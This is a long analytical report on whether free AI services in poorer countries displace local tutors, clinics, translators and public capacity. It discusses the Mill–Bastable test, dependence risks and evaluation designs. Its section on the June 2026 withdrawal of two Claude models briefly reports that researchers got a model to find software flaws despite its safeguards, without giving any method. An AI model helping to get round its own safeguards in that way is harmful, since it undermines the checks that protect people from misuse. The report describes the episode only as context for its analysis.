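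The argument from lost tax is weaker than it first appears. If income tax is 20%, the Kigali translator pays $20 a day at first and $12 after changing jobs. But the translator's business clients now have lower costs and higher profits, and tax on those profits might more than replace the missing $8. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that global technology companies take business from domestic firms and shrink the tax base, often while paying lower tax rates than small local businesses. Free AI would shrink the tax base only if local providers had been paying tax and the savings went to people or organisations that pay less. A private tutor who takes cash, for example, may pay no income tax.

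Local providers can also be easier to hold to account. A patient harmed by a clinical officer can complain to a professional council or sue in a local court, while a patient who followed a foreign chatbot's advice at home may have no practical way to do either. Losing this recourse is a real loss only where the council and the courts function. The loss is also smaller when a local clinic uses the AI, since the clinic remains responsible for its patients.

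Some public functions, such as disease surveillance, depend on work that people pay for or the government provides for other reasons. A nurse who treats three children with the same unusual fever in a week can report a possible outbreak. None of the families pays for that report, but it may protect the whole district. If the parents ask a chatbot instead and keep their children at home, the district health office may not learn of the cases. Free AI would weaken surveillance if it kept patients away from clinics and did not report their symptoms. It could strengthen surveillance if it reached families who never went to a clinic and reported unusual patterns while protecting their privacy. The ministry could make such reporting a condition of accepting the service.

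*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) similarly accepts foreign models and cloud services in low-risk commercial products but considers reliance on them "structurally problematic" in public systems that handle large volumes of work. The distinction makes sense if failure or loss of control would affect people who never chose the product. For example, a faulty disease-reporting system puts everyone at risk, which is more serious than a shop losing customers because of a bad chatbot.

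### The Mill and Bastable tests

These unpriced benefits can justify helping an infant industry, one that cannot compete yet but could after a period of learning. Mill made an exception to free trade for such industries. He wrote that one country may be ahead of another only because it started sooner, and that private investors can't be expected to bear the losses while the newcomers learn. But he accepted only temporary protection, and only where there was good reason to believe the industry would eventually manage without it. He also wanted the help to shrink over time.

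The Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable added that the industry's later gains must repay what the country spent on protecting it. Economists call the two conditions together the Mill–Bastable test (Melitz 2005, *When and how should infant industries be protected?*). A software industry would meet Mill's condition but fail Bastable's if a country spent $50 million helping it and it then survived unaided but produced only $10 million of extra benefits.

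Bastable's part of the test requires discounting, because the costs come first and money now is worth more than the same amount later. At a discount rate of 5%, $1.05 next year is worth $1 today. Suppose keeping a local industry alive costs $10 million a year for five years and then yields $8 million a year for the next ten. Without discounting, the gains total $80 million and the costs $50 million. At 5%, the first year's gain, which arrives at the end of year six, is worth only about $6 million today. All ten gains are worth $48.4 million, against costs of $43.3 million, so the industry passes. At 10%, the gains are worth $30.5 million and the costs $37.9 million, so it fails.

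The costs should include any grants and whatever users lose by paying more or getting a worse service. The gains should include benefits that spread to other firms, measured against what the same people would have produced elsewhere. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a local AI industry. Bastable doubted that governments could do the calculation well even for ordinary manufacturing, and he opposed protection in practice.

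History provides some support for both sides. Napoleon's blockade of British trade accidentally protected parts of France from British competition. The economist Réka Juhász compared French regions where the blockade disrupted trade by different amounts (summarized by the American Economic Association, 2017). Cotton spinning had been small and scattered, with its largest concentration in the south. Afterwards its centre moved north, to the areas with the most protection. This is good evidence that protection can build an industry, because no official had picked those regions for their promise, but it doesn't establish that France gained more than its consumers lost. In Turkey, by contrast, Anne Krueger and Baran Tuncer reported in 1982 that costs had not fallen faster in industries with more government protection.

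The full test suits firms better than public services. A ministry never expects its nurses or extension agents to support themselves from fees, so failing Mill's part of the test doesn't count against them. Bastable's comparison still applies. Keeping a nursing college open is worthwhile if the future benefit of its graduates exceeds the cost, including what else the ministry could have done with the money.

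### How fast AI progress changes the calculation

Melitz studied the test with a mathematical model that assumes a mature foreign industry with constant costs. This assumption is reasonable for many manufactured goods but poor for AI. Suppose a local service costs $10 a unit and gets 10% cheaper each year as its staff learn, while a foreign one costs $5. If the foreign cost stays at $5, the local service becomes cheaper after seven years. If the foreign cost also falls by 10% a year, the local service never catches up, and it fails Mill's part of the test unless it offers something the foreign service doesn't.

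Progress in AI can also make a skill lose value before it has repaid the cost of training. The table adjusts the earlier example to account for this and for the possibility that AI helps people learn faster.

| Case | Discount rate | Present value of costs | Present value of gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 43.3 | 48.4 | Passes |
| Original example | 10% | 37.9 | 30.5 | Fails |
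| Gains last five years instead of ten | 5% | 43.3 | 27.1 | Fails |
| Gains start at 8 and shrink by a tenth each year | 5% | 43.3 | 32.8 | Fails |
| Learning takes three years instead of five | 10% | 24.9 | 36.9 | Passes |

A small risk of obsolescence is enough to change the answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a new model makes the skill worthless and the government then stops paying. This has about the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5% to a little over 10%, so the industry fails. In this example, it fails at any yearly risk above about 1.5%. A more profitable industry could survive a larger risk, but 1.5% is a very low estimate for a skill such as translating ordinary text, given how quickly models have improved.

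The last row shows why fast progress in AI doesn't always weaken the case for supporting local industry. If engineers can use AI to learn their trade in three years, supporting them costs less and brings results sooner. Better foreign models can also lower costs for a company that builds on them, as Qwen did for Sunbird AI in Uganda. The case for support is therefore strongest for skills that become more valuable as models improve, such as connecting AI to a country's hospital records or testing it in local languages. It is weak for an industry whose intended products will be available free from the next general model.

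*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) similarly concludes that training the most advanced models is out of reach for states with little existing capability, and unnecessary for most of them. Adapting existing models costs far less and can serve languages and subjects that the global market ignores. By Mill's test, training advanced models would probably need permanent support, while adapting existing ones might not. But the prospects for adaptation depend partly on what foreign developers release. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, which could leave future local companies with less to build on.

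### Development strategy and poverty traps

Comparative advantage can change as people learn. Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish static comparative advantage, which is what a country does relatively best today, from dynamic comparative advantage, which is what it could come to do best. They write that half a century ago, advisers told South Korea its advantage was in growing rice. The government chose to industrialise instead, because no country had become rich by growing rice.

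South Korea's example suggests that today's prices alone can't show whether a country should keep an activity. A free service could lead a country to give one up just before its people would have become good at it. But South Korea is a famous success, and a fair test would also count countries that rejected similar advice and ended up with industries that never covered their costs. The manufacturing methods South Korea copied also changed more slowly than AI does.

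Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that other countries can follow its route. Automation is reducing the advantage of cheap labour, and poor countries will find it hard to catch up in AI when a few companies hold so much of the data and knowledge. They wrote this nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and free models have since made some of that technology easier to get. They suggest that poor countries concentrate on "steering the adoption of technologies" by favouring tools that create work for local people and adapting them to local needs. The Nigerian after-school programme, which paid teachers to supervise pupils' use of a free chatbot, is close to what they recommend. Replacing the teachers with a chatbot would not fit that advice, even if it cost less per pupil.

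They argue that the most efficient way to share technology is to put it in the public domain, with governments, donors or charities paying for it. A downloadable model comes much closer to this than a year's subscription. Their argument therefore bears more on what donors give than on whether it is free.

*Economic development reloaded* (Sundaram and Wesselbaum, 2025) also warns of dependence, in the form of "AI-poverty traps". In a poverty trap, being poor causes the conditions that keep a country poor. Here, a country with few engineers and poor infrastructure would rely on foreign AI, which would discourage local innovation and so leave the country with few engineers. In the University of Auckland's *Economists urge action to prevent 'AI poverty traps'* (2025), Sundaram compares this with foreign aid, which "can create dependency, reducing self-reliance and domestic initiatives".

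This is a coherent account of how a trap could work, but each link needs evidence. For the trap to exist, foreign AI must discourage more local innovation than it makes possible, and the effect must be strong enough to keep the country from recovering. The evidence from African AI companies is mixed on the first point and too recent to settle the second. The economists say only that AI "may" create such a trap, and their warning is not a case for keeping AI out. Their remedies include more outside help, such as grants, loans and investment incentives, as well as rules that would let countries tax AI activity within their borders. Sundaram is working on a project in Ethiopia that uses AI and mobile-money records to help small businesses get loans.

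### Supporting local capacity or withholding the service

If free AI threatens something valuable, a government or donor could withhold the service or pay to preserve what is at risk. Suppose a free AI tutor is worth $100,000 a year to a town after subtracting what local tutors lose, but it also ends $20,000 worth of teacher training that a local company provided as a by-product. Withholding the AI tutor would save the training but give up the $100,000 benefit. If a $15,000 grant could keep the training going, the town could have both the AI tutor and the training, and be $85,000 better off than without the AI.

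Economists prefer subsidies to tariffs for much the same reason. As Melitz explains, both can help a local industry learn, but a tariff also makes people buy less of the cheaper foreign product. Withholding free AI is like an extreme tariff in this respect. In Melitz's model, the best subsidy is never more than the gap between what the local product costs now and what it will cost once the industry has learned. If a page of medical translation costs $12 now and would eventually cost $7, the government should pay at most $5 a page. The subsidy should fall as the industry improves and stop when it has no more to learn.

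Help can be even more precise if it pays directly for the benefit the market neglects. Melitz cites this point from a 1969 paper by the economist Robert Baldwin but leaves it out of the model. For example, a donor worried that nobody will train radiologists can fund supervised training posts, and one worried that companies won't share what they learn can pay them to publish datasets or teach other firms' engineers. Keeping every existing tutoring or translation business open would cost more and might not preserve either benefit.

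But people can learn by doing only if they have work to do. A company that lives on grants and has no customers may learn mainly how to apply for grants. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that governments use their buying power to test, evaluate and expand useful AI in public services. A ministry that gets its AI free loses an opportunity to give a local company its first large contract. It could ask the donor to hire local companies for translation, testing and technical support, and to let them work on the parts that require judgement, because they will learn very little if they only put a local logo on a foreign product.

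Subsidies have to be paid for with taxes that can do harm elsewhere, and the government has to judge how fast the industry is learning. Melitz found that when officials don't know this, or can't easily adjust a subsidy, a limit on the quantity of imports can sometimes work better, because it gives less protection as local firms' costs fall. By analogy, a ministry might accept free licences for half its schools while a local company supplies the rest. This would be hard to enforce for a chatbot that any teacher can open on a phone, and pupils in the schools using the local product would lose out if it were worse.

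Support is also hard to end. The Spectator's *Mill on Infant Industries* (1911) reprints letters from the 1860s in which Mill, dismayed by how protectionists in Australia had used his exception, withdrew his recommendation of temporary tariffs. He still thought the economic argument was sound, but protected businesses had too much reason to keep their protection. He now preferred "some other mode of public aid". In another letter he suggested a yearly grant, which he thought a government was less likely to continue once it was no longer needed. A modern grant could have a fixed end date and depend on evidence of learning, such as falling costs or former trainees working elsewhere.

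Withholding AI can itself reduce local capacity. An earlier World Bank report warns that developing countries slow to adopt AI risk "premature de-professionalization", with less room to create highly skilled jobs. A Kenyan accounting firm without AI could lose its clients to a foreign firm that uses it. Waiting would also harm patients. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* points out that AI could improve people's lives, for example through better diagnosis of neglected diseases, in ways that may do little for long-run economic growth. A country shouldn't refuse those benefits just because they don't build an industry.

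Withholding the service makes more sense when it is bad, when it prevents children from learning, or when officials need a few months to arrange reporting and training. Otherwise direct support is usually the better choice, provided somebody pays for it. AI companies that give only usage credits would have to add their own money or find a donor.

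## What happens when a free service ends or changes its terms

A country's expected loss from relying on a free service depends on the chance that the service ends or gets worse, the time needed to replace it, and the harm done in the meantime. Suppose a group of clinics thinks there is a 10% chance each year of losing its free AI tool, which would take six months to replace. If the clinics would lose $20,000 worth of care in each of those months, their expected loss is 0.1 × 6 × $20,000, or $12,000 a year. They can't do much about the 10% chance, which depends on people in other countries, but if they found a way to replace the tool in three months, their expected loss would fall to $6,000 a year.

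A service that ends can still leave people better off than if they had never had it. Suppose nurses in a district find 100 cases of tuberculosis a year without an AI tool and 130 with it. If the tool disappears and the nurses have kept their skills, they go back to finding 100. If they are out of practice, they might find only 80 and take three years to recover, missing up to 60 cases they would have found if they had never had the tool. The district would still have gained if it had used the tool for five years, because the tool would have found 150 extra cases. It would have lost if the tool had lasted only a year, though skills might not fade that fast.

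### Why capacity takes longer to rebuild than to lose

A ministry can decide to stop admitting nursing students in a single budget meeting. Suppose it stops for two years because it expects AI to make nurses more productive. The course takes three years, so students already enrolled keep graduating and no hospital runs short. Then the AI service ends and the college reopens at once. No nurses graduate for the next two years, just when the country needs people to take over the AI's work. An evaluator who counted new nurses while the service was running would have found no decline.

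Reopening may also be harder than the example assumes. The lecturers may have taken other jobs, and the ministry has to pay for several years of teaching before it gets any nurses. Private investors who lost money on a training college may not want to fund another.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official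 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it complied. It cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). All its other models kept running.

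On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had added a filter to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passed them to an older Claude model.

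Evidence of harm to users in poorer countries is slight. One paying customer in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, wrote in *America Switched Off My AI* (2026) that they opened Claude Code to run a personal test of Fable 5 and found it unavailable. In Kenya, Ngugi reported in *Claude Users Face Service Disruptions as Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* (2026) that Claude was often failing to respond that week. Ngugi thought the suspension had probably contributed but offered no evidence. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated summary of talks between the two governments, mentions possible future disruption to Indian public services but "no current harm".

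This is unsurprising, since hardly anyone can come to depend on a model in three days. Early users hadn't found Fable 5 radically different from earlier models, according to Open Magazine's *Fable Flak*. The services described earlier also ran on other models. Penda's clinics in Kenya used GPT-4o in their trial, FarmerChat used small OpenAI models, and Rwandan teachers could still use the rest of Claude. The June case shows that the chance of a sudden withdrawal isn't zero, but it provides almost no evidence about the harm a long one would do.

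The political reaction was much larger than the practical effect. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that people in India called for open models and for a fund of $5 billion a year to build the country's own AI. In Senegal, Mohamet (2026) called the order a signal that Africa could no longer ignore in *Fable 5 et Mythos 5*.

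### Wayan Vota's argument

*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) draws the most detailed lesson for aid. Vota, who writes for ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, argues that access a foreign regulator can cancel on a Friday afternoon is "a subscription with a kill switch" rather than a national capability. The people who lose access are rarely the target. For example, a health worker whose screening tool runs on an American model can lose it over a dispute unrelated to health.

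Vota considers it unrealistic for African countries to train their own leading models this decade. He divides an AI service into layers, such as the data, the languages, the evaluation, the place where the model runs and the power to switch it off, and argues that countries can afford to own most of the layers that determine whether a tool helps a Malawian nurse. He mainly recommends a small downloaded model, adapted with local data and installed on the health worker's own phone, where a US government order can't stop it.

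Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that runs on a phone, but it may be less able than a large one and so miss more errors every day. Suppose a large foreign model catches 10 errors a day in a group of clinics and a small one on their phones catches 8. Over a year, the small model catches 2,920 errors, while the large one catches 3,460 even if it is down for 19 days. Clinics that use the large model and keep the small one as a backup catch 3,612. In this example, the plan in Vota's title, to borrow the best foreign models while building something local underneath, works better than giving up the foreign models. That could change if the large model were likely to disappear for good.

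The risk of losing access through a measure like the June order is not specific to free services. The order cut off people who paid, and it came from a government whose decision Anthropic opposed. Neither a donor's good intentions nor a paid contract protects against this kind of withdrawal.

Similar orders remain possible. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August the government reportedly completed a framework for reviewing leading models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access for testing. If that works, future disputes should more often delay a new model than remove one that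 people are using. A clinic can cope with a delay much more easily, because it hasn't yet changed its work to use the new model.

### The closure of USAID

The end of most American aid programmes in 2025 is better evidence of what happens when people lose a service they have relied on for years, though it applies to AI only by analogy. The US government froze most foreign aid in January and announced in March that it had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, its aid agency. USAID closed on 1 July.

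The World Health Organization surveyed its offices in 108 countries, mostly poorer ones, in March and April. About 70% reported disruption to health services, and more than half reported job losses among health workers. These were quick reports from office staff, and they covered cuts by other donors too. Many governments were trying to find or move money to fill the gaps. This is an early sign that governments replace some lost aid. Researchers who study the fungibility of health aid had said nobody knew whether they do.

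South Africa's HIV programme shows that a small part of a budget can matter a great deal. The United States had been paying for about 17% of the programme, including many of its staff, while the South African government bought nearly all the drugs. Reuters reported, using national laboratory data, that tests to check whether treatment was working fell by up to 21% in some groups of patients in March and April 2025. Other causes may have contributed, but the government still had its drugs and laboratories. It had lost people who brought patients in. Similarly, a clinic that has arranged its work around a free AI tool could find it hard to lose, even if the tool costs only a few cents a patient to provide.

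These disruptions don't show that USAID had crowded out local provision, because a clinic that loses its American funding closes whether or not it had replaced a government clinic.

Some people see AI as a way to fill the gap left by aid. In Miolene (2025), *As foreign aid falters, can AI step in?*, Maha Hosain Aziz of New York University warned that communities could swap one dependency for another. Rikin Gandhi, who runs Digital Green, described FarmerChat as "a less dependent form of aid" because it costs so little that farmers could keep using it. Gandhi has a point about money, since a ministry could take over a cheap app far more easily than a payroll of nurses, but the low cost doesn't help if the company that supplies the model withdraws it.

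### Smaller changes in terms

Most changes will be less dramatic than an export order. Anthropic, for example, had planned from the start to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers would then have to pay by use until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. When the model came back in July, subscribers could for one week spend up to half their weekly allowance on it. Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) reported that from 20 July Anthropic included it permanently in its more expensive plans, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to pay by use after a one-time $100 credit.

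If the Claude Pro licences for Rwandan educators follow the ordinary terms, those teachers kept Claude in July but lost regular use of its best model, Fable 5. At $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), the $100 credit would have bought about 1,000 lesson plans of 2,000 tokens each, before counting the cost of the teachers' prompts. Willison thought competition from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi had forced Anthropic to be more generous than it had planned. Free users can therefore benefit from competition for paying customers, but they have little influence over it.

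When a grant ends, someone else has to pay for the licences. At $20 a month each, 2,000 licences would cost $480,000 a year, and a ministry that learns this in the last month of the grant may have no budget for it. The ministry could ask teachers to pay, but in the trials with mosquito nets and medicines, people's willingness to pay for something they used to get free varied by product.

A company may also retire an old model, usually because it has a better one. But when clinics move AI Consult to a newer model, the new model may make different mistakes, or more of them. Testing needn't be expensive. At the $9.17 per assessment that the Rwandan study paid experts, a ministry could have 500 of the new model's answers checked once for about $4,600. It would need enough notice to do this before the old model is withdrawn.

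### Safeguards and what they cost

A country can protect itself by using open-weight models, which can be downloaded. JibuDocs in Kenya and Sunbird AI in Uganda build on such models. They are also cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, a gap that would matter little for most advice to farmers.

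But the $3.48 is the price of using DeepSeek's model as a paid service. A ministry that wants full control has to buy computers, keep them powered and pay engineers who could earn more elsewhere. If it rents computers from a cloud service instead, it may still depend on a foreign company. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports that foreign firms supply 80% to 90% of Africa's cloud services. Even so, the ministry would be better off than with a closed model, because it could move the same model to another company's machines. Whether it buys or rents, it would have to update the model's medical advice itself when treatment guidelines change.

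Contracts with notice periods protect a ministry from sudden changes by the donor itself. A donor could promise 90 days' notice before it raises a price, shrinks an allowance or retires a model, and could state the second-year price at the start. This would be a small burden on the company, and a ministry loses nothing by asking. Notice would not have helped in June, because the order took effect at once. The promise may also be hard to enforce, especially in a memorandum of understanding, and a court cannot order a refund for a free service. It might be better for the donor to promise that the ministry will keep its own records, test questions and training data in a form that other software can read.

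Those files make it easier to change suppliers. After the June order, HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026) predicted that Indian technology companies would build systems that can switch between models. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, of the consultancy Gartner, advised companies to choose replacement models themselves, according to the risk of each task, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models. For example, a clinic might let any model draft its letters but allow only models it has tested to comment on doses.

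Being able to switch models takes engineering time, and the clinic has to test at least two models in every language it uses. It also protects the clinic less than it appears to if all the alternatives come from one country. The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A Rwandan ministry with one American supplier and one Chinese or European model would be safer than one with three American suppliers.

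Staff who keep practising without AI protect a service against any interruption, including a power cut. Nurses could practise by working without the tool one day a month, but they would lose its help on about 5% of working days. Practising on past cases instead would take time away from patients. A clinic should also find out how many patients its staff can treat without the tool. If three nurses see 90 people a day with it and could safely see 60 without it, the clinic needs to decide in advance which 30 can wait.

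Practice can't help people who had no professional to begin with, as seems true of many FarmerChat users in Kenya. The useful preparation for them is a backup service that somebody has funded and tested before the first one fails. It can be as simple as recorded advice by telephone.

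## How evaluations of AI deployments could count displacement

Donors could protect local capacity more easily if their evaluations detected any decline in it while the free service was still running. The main programmes for evaluating AI in low- and middle-income countries rarely collect the evidence needed to do this. Their evaluators study the AI and its users in detail but learn little about the clinics, tutors and public bodies that might otherwise have served those users.

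### What evaluators measure now

One widely promoted framework sorts AI evaluations into four levels. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* builds on an earlier article that the fund wrote with the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, and J-PAL, an MIT-based research network specialising in randomised trials. Thirty experts in subjects from computer science to economics debated the framework in December 2025, according to the center's *The London Convening*. The center's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) summarises the version released in April 2026.

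At level 1, engineers test whether the AI gives good answers. At level 2, product managers track whether people keep using it. At level 3, researchers measure changes in what users know, feel or do, and at level 4 they measure whether users' lives improve, for example through better health or higher incomes.

A level 4 evaluation compares people who used the product with similar people who didn't. The playbook notes that the comparison group may have a human teacher rather than nothing. Such a comparison would show whether pupils learn more from the AI or the teacher, but not whether the school later hires fewer teachers. The playbook discusses spillovers mainly as a threat to the comparison, because people who aren't supposed to have the AI may get access to it. The minimum steps it recommends for each level don't include any measure of local suppliers.

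J-PAL has invited research on displacement, though applicants can study other topics. The example questions in *Project AI Evidence* (2025), a J-PAL call for proposals, include whether AI has displacement effects and how they vary between labour markets, whether patients who use AI rely less on existing health services, and whether giving health workers AI is better value than training more of them. J-PAL supported four trials and four pilots in the first round. Its *Leading on AI for Social Good* features four of these studies, on teaching, heart disease, coffee farming and job-matching, but the descriptions mention no outcomes for local suppliers who might lose business.

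J-PAL already requires its grantees to report what each programme costs, and adds $1,000 to each award to help them collect the figures. It could ask for a few figures on local suppliers in the same way. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) suggests comparing AI with alternatives that don't use it, though it says completed studies are still scarce.

A trial in Sierra Leone may come closest to measuring displacement. Johanna Barop and Joseph Levine of Oxford University will study how giving poor communities access to an AI model by text message affects the labour market, with support from Schmidt Sciences, an American research funder. A fall in the number of people who earn money by giving advice or writing letters would be direct evidence of crowding out. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* lists the effect of AI on "worker displacement and adjustment" as one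 of two funding priorities for 2026.

The largest of these evaluation programmes is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which has $60 million from the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, a British health charity. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invites studies of AI that helps frontline health workers make decisions. The funders want evidence on workload, consultation time, referrals, costs, fairness, trust and health. Referrals could hint at displacement, since a clinic that sends fewer patients to the district hospital may be using AI in place of the hospital's doctors. But the funders don't ask whether nearby clinics lose patients or whether the health ministry changes its hiring plans.

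EVAH also excludes tools that patients use directly, the kind most likely to draw them away from a local clinic. Its longest projects last 24 months, too short to see whether fewer nurses qualify. But EVAH should strengthen local research capacity, because an organisation based in one of the target regions must lead each project and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there.

AI companies publish less. Anthropic says it is committed to "candidly sharing" what it learns from its beneficial deployments. Its account of them describes who uses Claude and what for, but gives no figures on local suppliers. Anthropic also runs an Economic Index that tracks AI's effect on the labour market. According to Ohlenburg and Gandhi, Digital Green is evaluating FarmerChat at all four levels, with randomised trials still to come. The FarmerChat trial in Nakuru, described earlier, is unusual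 because its main outcomes include farmers' use of extension services.

None of these programmes requires evaluators to record what happens to local suppliers' customers, prices, staff or trainees. Some of the studies they fund may do so anyway, but donors can compare the results only if researchers measure the same things.

### What a comparison of users and non-users can miss

A trial can count harm to non-users as a benefit to users. Suppose every pupil in a town would score 50 on a maths test if nobody had an AI tutor. Researchers give half the pupils a free one, and two of the town's best tutors leave because many families have stopped paying for lessons. The pupils with AI score 55, while the others, some of whom had been learning from those two tutors, score 48. Comparing the two groups gives a benefit of 7 points, but 2 of those points come from the harm to pupils without AI.

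The researchers would report a benefit of 7 points, because the pupils with AI gained 5 points and the others lost 2, but the average for the town rose by only 1.5. Although the two groups were chosen properly, both relied on the same tutors, so the comparison group no longer showed what would have happened without the AI.

The playbook recommends assigning whole schools or villages to the AI, which reduces this problem if each village has its own suppliers. This approach doesn't help if a vet serves ten villages and five of them get a free app for advice on sick animals. The vet may lose enough customers in those five to close the practice, which would leave the other five without a vet too. So researchers should find out how far suppliers travel before deciding what counts as a separate market.

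Even with separate markets, researchers will find displacement only if they collect data on suppliers. In the Mexican food box trial, researchers had data on village prices, and in the Ugandan health trial, researchers asked families about both government and NGO workers.

### Designs that could detect displacement

The most informative design would vary the share of people in each market who get the AI. Researchers might randomly divide 90 towns into three groups and offer a free AI health adviser to no households in the first group, 30% in the second and 80% in the third. They would then count paid consultations at local clinics. The table gives invented results for an average town.

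| Households offered the AI | AI consultations a month | Paid local consultations a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 300 | 970 |
| 80% | 800 | 770 |

At 30% coverage, 300 AI consultations displace 30 local ones, a rate of 0.1. A donor who had tested only that level would expect 800 AI consultations to displace 80 local ones. They would actually displace 230, because the 500 extra AI consultations displace 200 local ones, a rate of 0.4. Food aid in Ethiopia showed a similar pattern, in which small shipments appeared harmless but larger ones were disruptive.

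This design also shows how the AI affects households that weren't offered it. If they are less healthy in the 80% towns than in the towns with no AI, they have probably lost something they used to rely on. If they are healthier, they may be benefiting from shorter queues.

Such a trial is expensive because its precision depends mainly on the number of towns, not the number of households in each. J-PAL's grants of up to $200,000 might not cover one, but EVAH's grants of up to $3 million probably could. Researchers would also struggle to withhold an app that anyone can download, but they can vary how much help people get with using it, by installing it for them or paying for their data. That would measure the effect of extra use but miss any displacement that had already happened everywhere.

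Surveys of suppliers are cheaper and could accompany almost any trial. Researchers should list the suppliers before the service begins and follow everyone on the list, including those who close. Suppose a town has 100 private tutors with 11 pupils each. A year after a free AI tutor arrives, 20 have stopped tutoring and the other 80 have 12 pupils each. Their total number of pupils has fallen from 1,100 to 960, but a researcher who interviewed only the tutors still working would conclude that business had grown.

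The survey should cover fees and working hours, because tutors' incomes may fall long before they quit. It should also include tutors who started after the AI arrived, since it may have helped some of them set up. Tutors have a reason to exaggerate their losses, so researchers should check their answers against payment records or ask families how much they spend on lessons. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth is helping to fund a study of this kind on how the expansion of public preschools in Chicago affected private childcare providers.

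For public services, evaluators can find useful evidence in hiring plans, training places and draft budgets. Suppose two groups of similar districts each planned an average of 40 extension posts per district. Districts with a free farm advice app filled an average of 30, while those without it filled 36. Tight budgets or slow recruitment would explain four of the ten unfilled posts in the average district with the app, and the app may explain the other six. The estimate would be stronger if a lottery had decided which districts got the app.

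Researchers need copies of these plans from before the donor announces the service. A ministry that hears in March about free AI arriving in September may drop a training course in April, and a baseline survey in August would then record the smaller programme as the starting point. Decisions that cover a whole country are the hardest to study because they leave no unaffected region for comparison. If a nursing college admits fewer students, researchers can compare the intake with the college's earlier plan, with colleges in neighbouring countries, or with courses in professions the AI doesn't affect. Each comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, but together they are much better than no record.

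When a grant ends, researchers can measure dependence and deskilling. Suppose 60 clinics are about to lose their free AI licences. The donor could pay for six more months at 30 of them, chosen by lottery. Comparing the two groups would show how much the clinics lose without the tool, and whether patients find care elsewhere. Comparing the clinics that lost the tool with clinics that never had it would help show whether staff have become worse at working unaided. To avoid putting patients at risk, researchers could test staff with actors who describe the symptoms of a known disease.

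### The Bellmon determination

American food aid has had a rule against displacement since 1977. The Bellmon amendment requires US agencies to determine, before supplying food, that the receiving country can store it and that it will not substantially discourage or interfere with local production or marketing. *International Food Assistance* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how two agencies applied the amendment.

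USAID staff in the receiving country prepared a statement that a project complied, often using an outside analysis of local markets. Some of these analyses included recommendations on how much food the country could take without disturbing its markets. The Department of Agriculture, which ran separate food programmes, required a written analysis and a senior official's approval. When it planned to let charities sell the food, its officials informally treated sales above 10% of the local market as a possible problem. They could also consider whether the aid would make farming a lower priority for government investment, or make people dependent on imports by changing their diets. Critics now raise similar worries about AI leading to lost investment and dependence.

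The agencies often signed agreements before completing the paperwork. Among projects that started in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, GAO found that USAID had documented its determination on time for five of its eight development projects. The other three were all in Bangladesh, where staff thought a new approval process already covered the requirement. The Department of Agriculture had documented its determination on time for only two of its 18 school-feeding projects. For nine, it had completed neither the analysis nor the approval before signing. For the other seven, it had finished the analysis, but the approval was late or undated. Officials called this an oversight, and in at least two cases they discovered it only because of the audit.

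The agencies were also doing little to find out whether the food had done any harm, which late paperwork alone doesn't show. GAO read 35 final evaluations or reports on earlier projects, and only one discussed effects on local markets. Its evaluator thought the project might have made local rice slightly less competitive but judged the amount too small to be disruptive.

GAO therefore analyzed food prices itself, using past trends and seasonal patterns to predict monthly prices in nine countries that had received American food. It compared these predictions with actual prices from August 2015 to July 2016. The actual price was unusually low in 209 of 1,765 cases, or 12%. GAO acknowledged that its method couldn't identify the cause, and that weather and other factors also affect prices.

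The 12% is also weak evidence of harm because GAO counted any price more than one standard deviation below the prediction as unusually low. If the differences between actual and predicted prices followed a bell curve, about 16% of prices would be that low by chance alone. Some markets may still have been harmed. In Guatemala, where 7 of 15 prices were unusually low, white maize cost about 17% less than predicted in August 2015, while American food was being distributed in several regions. In Malawi, maize prices fell below the prediction during a distribution, and local experts thought the aid might have been responsible. They also said the lower prices helped people eat during a historic drought.

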